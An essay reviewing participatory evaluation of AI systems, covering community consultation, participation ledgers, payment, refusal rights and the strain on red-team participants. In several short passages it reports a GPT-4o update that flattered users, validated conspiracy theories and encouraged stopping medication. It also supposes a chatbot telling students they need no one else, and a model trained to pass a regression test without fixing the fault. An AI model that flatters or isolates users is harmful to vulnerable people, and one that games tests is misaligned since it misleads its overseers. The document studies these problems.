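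In October 2025, while the cases were under way, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Regulators were also looking into chatbots' effects on children, so it isn't possible to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Lawyers for the families then raised a new concern about the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. Removing a feature can therefore be a reason to redraw the map too. The young users about to lose the feature best understand that risk, but a map drawn to find out whether the chats were harmful might not include anyone who could describe what losing them would be like.

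### Model updates

Suppose the company behind the charity's chatbot replaces the model, and the replies become longer and warmer. Students who have used it for months can compare the two versions, while new students may notice things that regular users have come to accept. The charity also needs an engineer who can say what changed, because the name on the screen and the layout of the app may be the same. Earlier test results may no longer apply. Gemini's ableism scores, for example, changed from one version to the next.

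In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues use the episode to show that users can spot a problem that a developer's own tests have missed. But they think OpenAI noticed partly because the problem was easy to share. It affected all sorts of users, and the examples were often funny or shocking. A fault that affects only a few people, or that develops over months, may never attract that kind of attention.

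User feedback had also helped cause the problem. Frik and colleagues note that OpenAI partly attributed it to a training signal based in part on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user may approve of a flattering reply when she reads it and object only once she sees that the chatbot flatters everyone, so an evaluator who only counted these ratings would have missed the objection.

### Rerunning a community's concerns as tests

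Even if users persuade a developer to fix a fault, a later update can bring it back. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger to guard against this. The ledger is a structured record that links each public contribution, such as a complaint or a workshop comment, to any change developers made in response. Each change comes with a "test of change" that shows how the system behaved before and after. Developers rerun this test on every new version.

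In Mushkani's illustration, residents point out that AI-generated pictures of a proposed public space leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger stores the prompt and their reason for objecting. The developers fix the fault and write a test with prompts and instructions for scoring the pictures. If a later version fails the test, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to request that the organisation pause the feature until the developers have repaired and retested it. The ledger can also record credits towards payment for people whose tests remain useful.

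The charity could do something similar if several students complained that the chatbot had told them they didn't need anyone else to talk to. Its test could contain 20 messages in the students' own words, and a model would pass only if none of its replies discouraged the student from seeking other support. The students would check that the messages sound realistic, and a counsellor would help write the scoring instructions. If the company's next model failed, the charity could switch off the chatbot, but it could not force the company to retrain the model unless the company had agreed to act on the test results.

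Nobody has yet shown that the ledger works in practice. Mushkani developed it from the documents of four urban AI projects and confirmed that sample entries fit the proposed data format. Such a record might be useful because three of the projects only partly explained how people's contributions had led to particular changes, and the fourth did not explain it at all. The paper reports no long-term use of the ledger in a working public service, but it offers a plan for testing whether an outsider could trace a complaint to a change and whether a voucher would delay a release.

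Rerunning a test made from last year's complaints can show that an old fault has returned, but not that a new one has appeared. The 20 messages will become outdated as students' slang changes, and a developer who knows them could train the model to pass the test without fixing the wider problem. A short test also can't measure some of the most important concerns, such as whether students sleep less or stop seeing their counsellors. Even if the new model passes every old test, the charity should still ask students and their families what has changed since the update.

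## Whether participation changes anything and who benefits

A developer can consult the right people by a suitable method and still release the same product. Suppose ten tenants warn a city that its housing chatbot sends people to a phone line that nobody answers. Minutes of the meeting would prove that the city obtained their input. To prove uptake, meaning that the input changed the evaluation, the system or a decision, an evaluator would have to compare the chatbot before and after the meeting and rule out other reasons for any change. Even if the warning led the city to fix the chatbot, the tenants may not have benefited. Some gave up an afternoon's pay to attend, and some may have lost their homes before the fix.

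### A catalogue of 131 projects

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects. The catalogue combines a published review of 95 projects with cases found by searching for terms such as "co-design" and following links from civic technology organisations. To qualify, a project had to use AI and have a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions. User testing alone did not count. The table shows the stages at which people took part, and a project can appear in several rows.

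| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Collecting data | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Training the model | 16 | 12% |
| Developing the model | 9 | 7% |

People often helped to decide what problem to solve or how to oversee a system, but they seldom helped to build the model.

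It is harder to tell how much influence participants had. Mushkani classed 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. These labels describe the arrangements that a project documented, not the results, so participants may have had less power than the labels suggest. A project in which residents and engineers held design workshops could count as co-design even if the engineers ignored every suggestion.

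Mushkani's entry rule also excluded projects that gave people no way to have influence, so the catalogue cannot show how common token participation is. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about the field and describes most efforts as consulting people briefly or at a single stage and leaving the main decisions to experts. The two accounts are compatible because Mushkani left out many projects of this kind.

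Mushkani warns against treating the catalogue as a census. The searches mainly used English and German sources, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe. Only 29 records give an end date, so it is hard to tell how long the arrangements lasted.

A project in Montréal measured whether participation had changed a model. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on AI-generated pictures of public spaces. Community members contributed 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. It then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used them to adjust an image generator. At a later workshop, residents compared pictures from the adjusted and original models. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100.

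Residents preferred the adjusted model in 70% of the judgements that expressed a preference, but in only a third of all judgements. This is evidence of modest uptake, but because the residents were judging pictures, it can't show whether any street became easier to use.

Uptake can also mean that developers decide not to build something. *Participatory AI* (2025), a comparison of Scandinavian cases, reports that participants in the Wikinsert project rejected automation, which saved the developers from building features nobody wanted.

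### Who gains from a better model

In *Provocation: Who benefits from "inclusion" in Generative AI?*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) question the promise that people who help improve a model will benefit as a result. They wrote the paper for the same workshop as Kahn and Kohli's.

Their case study is about Thuy, an invented activist who works to preserve Vietnamese culture. A technology company invites her and others to label photographs of Vietnamese cultural objects, which it will use to train and evaluate an image generator. The company pays them once and keeps control of the data and the model. Thuy hopes the work will improve how media around the world depict Vietnam.

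Several barriers could keep Thuy from getting that benefit. The company may charge for the improved model, which would mean selling her community something that depended on the community's own work. Even if the model is free, people who lack a reliable internet connection or can't use the interface will not benefit. Thuy might still gain indirectly if advertisers use the model to make accurate pictures of Vietnamese people. But Dalal and colleagues cite media studies research that finds visibility alone does not improve a group's material circumstances.

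The better model could also do harm. A textbook publisher that can generate accurate pictures of Vietnamese life may stop paying Vietnamese people for advice. Others could use the same realism to impersonate people or spread misinformation.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their case is speculative. They based it on their experience as AI researchers, so it identifies ways a benefit might fail to arrive but doesn't show how often that happens. They still want marginalised communities to take part in evaluation, and they ask organisers to be honest about who will be able to use the improved system and what the promised benefits depend on.

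One objection is that most paid workers do not own what they help to make. A translator of a car manual, for example, has no claim on the car's profits. If the company had simply offered Thuy a fair wage for labelling, the wage would be her benefit. The argument is much stronger when an organiser recruits people by promising that their community will gain, because the organiser should then have some reason to believe that promise.

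Who benefits from participation depends on the system being evaluated. If claimants find that a free benefits chatbot gives the wrong deadline, and the agency corrects it, other claimants benefit too. But correcting an error can make some systems more dangerous to the people who reported it. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) describes developers collecting images from racial minorities to reduce bias in image recognition. Those communities may then be harmed when the improved technology makes predictive policing possible. Evaluators who ask people to find errors should therefore also ask who will use the corrected system, and on whom.

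### The legibility trap

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why public agencies keep consulting communities and then deploy their systems largely unchanged. An agency documents a consultation with records such as attendance counts and coded comments, and it usually chooses the categories before anyone speaks. A worry about data security fits those categories, but a demand to scrap the system may not. If it doesn't, the demand is left out of the record, and the agency can still truthfully say that it consulted people.

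Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify what they govern. They do not think the trap requires bad faith, since even a sincere official can process only what the forms allow.

Researchers analysed 22 documents about three public systems in the United States. One is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child welfare tool in which a reanalysis found racial bias. The county states in its FAQ that it sought the community's views at six meetings. An evaluation of the process lists caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge among those involved. None of the documents names affected families as participants. In a separate study, families said that the tool treats poverty as a sign of risk, but no official document in the collection records this as an objection to the design.

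Detroit police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without public input or city council approval. When the council considered extending the contract in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told it that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one councillor explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a criticism of racial surveillance as just one preference among others. In 2021 Detroit began to require a public hearing and a council vote before the police could acquire new surveillance technology, but the law exempts urgent circumstances, which the police define.

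The third case, Oakland in California, is a partial escape from the trap. By law, the city council must consider advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission before it approves surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's relative success to four conditions:

- The law allowed for a binding refusal before any particular consultation began.
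- The oversight body was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, instead of residents having to justify their objections.
- The police had to report on its use every year.

Even so, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents that the commission had requested.

### Whether the cases support the general claim

The cases support parts of the argument better than the whole. The Allegheny case shows that an official account of community engagement can leave out the people a system affects most. But the county may not have invited them, in which case they gave no input for its categories to filter out.

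The evidence from Detroit is weaker. Petty's testimony and the councillor's reply come from a public radio station's report, which cannot show what the council's own records omitted. Pandey and Saxena's reading, that the council could not process her objection, is possible, but the councillors may also have understood the objection and rejected it. Nothing in the exchange shows which happened.

Later events in Oakland showed that the commission could only advise, while the council could issue a binding refusal. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a new contract for cameras that read licence plates, according to Piedmont Exedra. The council approved the contract 7–1 that December. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) reports that the city had still not signed it by August 2026. Nobody had explained why, so the delay is not good evidence that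 the commission's advice worked.

Other cities have given up such cameras. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) reports that San Diego's council voted 7–0 in November 2026 to end its arrangement with the same supplier after public opposition. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) describes cities near San Francisco that restricted or dropped the cameras after residents criticized them, while many San Francisco officials continued to support them. Public demands can therefore lead a public institution to stop using a system.

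Pandey and Saxena say that their claim would be refuted by a single case in which a co-design process gave a community real accountability over a deployed public system without outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed. San Diego would not count, because elected councillors made the decision under public pressure, not through a co-design process. But a test this narrow excludes much of the evidence on whether institutions can respond to fundamental objections.

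Another limitation is that all three cases are American and public, and none involves generative AI. Pandey and Saxena both coded the documents and settled differences by discussion, but they do not report how often they initially agreed. The safest conclusion is that a consultation record may omit the most basic objections. The documents do not establish that systems go ahead because of the choice of categories rather than politics or budgets.

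An evaluator can easily guard against this omission. They could include "do not release this system" as a category when coding comments, and quote people's reasons in the published results.

### Payment

Critics of token participation have suggested several remedies, and payment is the most common in practice. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) examined 73 studies that involved participants. Researchers reported paying participants in 38 studies and did not report whether they paid them in 30.

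Payment guarantees participants some benefit, whatever happens to the system. It can also pressure people who need the money into accepting a task they would rather avoid. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024) reports that workshop participants raised this concern and encouraged funders to give resources directly to community partners. Paying people in full even if they stop early reduces the pressure to finish, but not the pressure to sign up.

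None of this shows that paid advice is more likely to change a decision. The panelists on automated driving each received $150, but the author did not change his paper.

Some proposals would give participants a continuing share of the benefits. Dalal and colleagues suggest that future licences could provide royalties while a model that depicts a community remains in use. The credits in Mushkani's Participation Ledger are also only a proposal. Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit in New Zealand that built its own transcription models for the Māori language, already has a related arrangement. It licenses its data only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, keep within the terms of consent and pass any benefits back to Māori people. Dalal and colleagues give no figures for the benefits returned.

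### Reasons, refusal and control of the questions

A developer that rejects advice could at least publish its reasons. Judging by Reuel and colleagues' interviews, companies have little incentive to do this voluntarily, so a law or contract would probably have to require it. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publicly record demands that a system not be deployed.

Oakland offers some evidence on mandatory disclosure. The city's law requires the police to report annually on how they use surveillance technology, and residents learned from the report covering 2025 that the cameras had recorded more than half a billion licence plates. The law has given opponents facts they could not have gathered themselves. But it did not stop the council from overriding the commission, and nobody has compared Oakland with a similar city that lacks such a law.

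Participation would go further if it included a right to refuse. Dalal and colleagues want organisers to allow for participants deciding that a project's harms outweigh its benefits. They cite queer researchers who noticed that voice-cloning tools imitated gay speakers poorly, but decided not to develop a better tool because others might use it to monitor or mock gay people.

That example shows that people can refuse when they control the work. A community that wants to stop someone else's product is in a much weaker position. Te Hiku Media can withhold data it owns, and San Diego's council could end a contract the city had signed, but residents beside a data centre may control neither the data nor the contract. The Participation Ledger's vouchers for requesting a pause remain untested.

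Refusal also raises the problem of who decides when members of a community disagree. A gay man who is losing his voice to illness might badly want an accurate clone of it. In Detroit, the councillor who voted for facial recognition claimed to speak for victims of crime, some of whom were presumably also Black residents under surveillance. Giving "the community" a veto requires a procedure for settling such disagreements, and the examples of refusal do not include one.

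Participants can also share control of the questions. In *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), queer researchers invited other members of the queer AI community to rethink bias bounties, which reward people for finding bias in a system. The participants could criticise the bounties themselves instead of only looking for bias within them.

There is reasonable evidence that participation changes what an evaluation covers. Participants in the University of Glasgow's workshops on health tools wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and Montréal's six criteria came from concepts that residents supplied. But whoever reduced those 634 concepts to six criteria had a powerful role. Neither project ran a comparison version in which only specialists wrote the questions, so neither shows whether shared control leads to better decisions.

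### Repeated requests

All the remedies require more work from participants. The UW Tech Policy Lab estimates that a Diverse Voices panelist contributes about six hours. If ten developers each recruited the same six members of a residents' association, those members would contribute a total of about 360 hours. Organised groups are the easiest to find, so they are likely to receive the most requests.

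Oversight can be even more demanding. Oakland's commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to obtain information from the city. In Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people to testify without ever giving them a substantive answer is itself a harm, because it gradually reduces their capacity to act politically. Petty's account alone is weak evidence for that theory, since a long campaign can exhaust people even when officials do answer.

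Evaluators can reduce the burden on a community by checking what it has already told others before asking again. Mushkani hopes the catalogue of projects will help people find related work and avoid duplicating it, but has not yet tested it with users. Reusing old testimony needs care, because someone who described an eviction to a university may not want a software company to have the account.

*Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which describes annotation workshops connected with media coverage of feminicide (the killing of women because they are women), recommends letting participants decide how, and how much, to engage. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) proposes scorecards for rating how well a project handled the burden on participants, their pay and their feedback. Evaluators could easily adopt these scorecards, but they haven't been shown to work.

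### Distress from harmful material

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* provides unusually direct evidence that participation can cause psychological harm. In this South Korean study, 20 graduates spent 45 minutes testing chatbots for stereotypes about their universities and completed questionnaires before and after. Their distress and negative feelings rose sharply, with effect sizes of about 1.1 and 1.0, where 0.8 counts as large. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

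Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. Yet 14 thought the session was too short, and many found a sense of purpose in protecting others like them. One described feeling hurt by a chatbot's replies and proud of having provoked them.

The researchers warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. People trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Afterwards, participants did a breathing exercise and had a debriefing.

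These precautions did not prevent the distress, although it might have been worse without them. The study had no comparison group, and participants completed the second questionnaire before the breathing exercise, so the study cannot show whether the exercise helped or how long the feelings lasted. Nobody later reported sustained distress. Excluding vulnerable applicants protects them, but the results may therefore understate the risk to an ordinary group of volunteers.

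Paid testers inside organisations face similar problems for much longer. In *Organization Matters* (2025), testers of generative AI said their employers did little to acknowledge the toll of the work. One said managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic content from men to women, partly out of concern for the men's health. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) looks for safeguards in jobs with comparable strains, such as acting, conflict photography and content moderation. Its recommendations still need to be tested with people who test AI.

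Anyone who recruits people to read harmful output should tell them beforehand whether a developer has agreed to act on what they find. One of the Korean participants accepted the pain because she thought "these wounds have to accumulate for AI to become more ethically robust".
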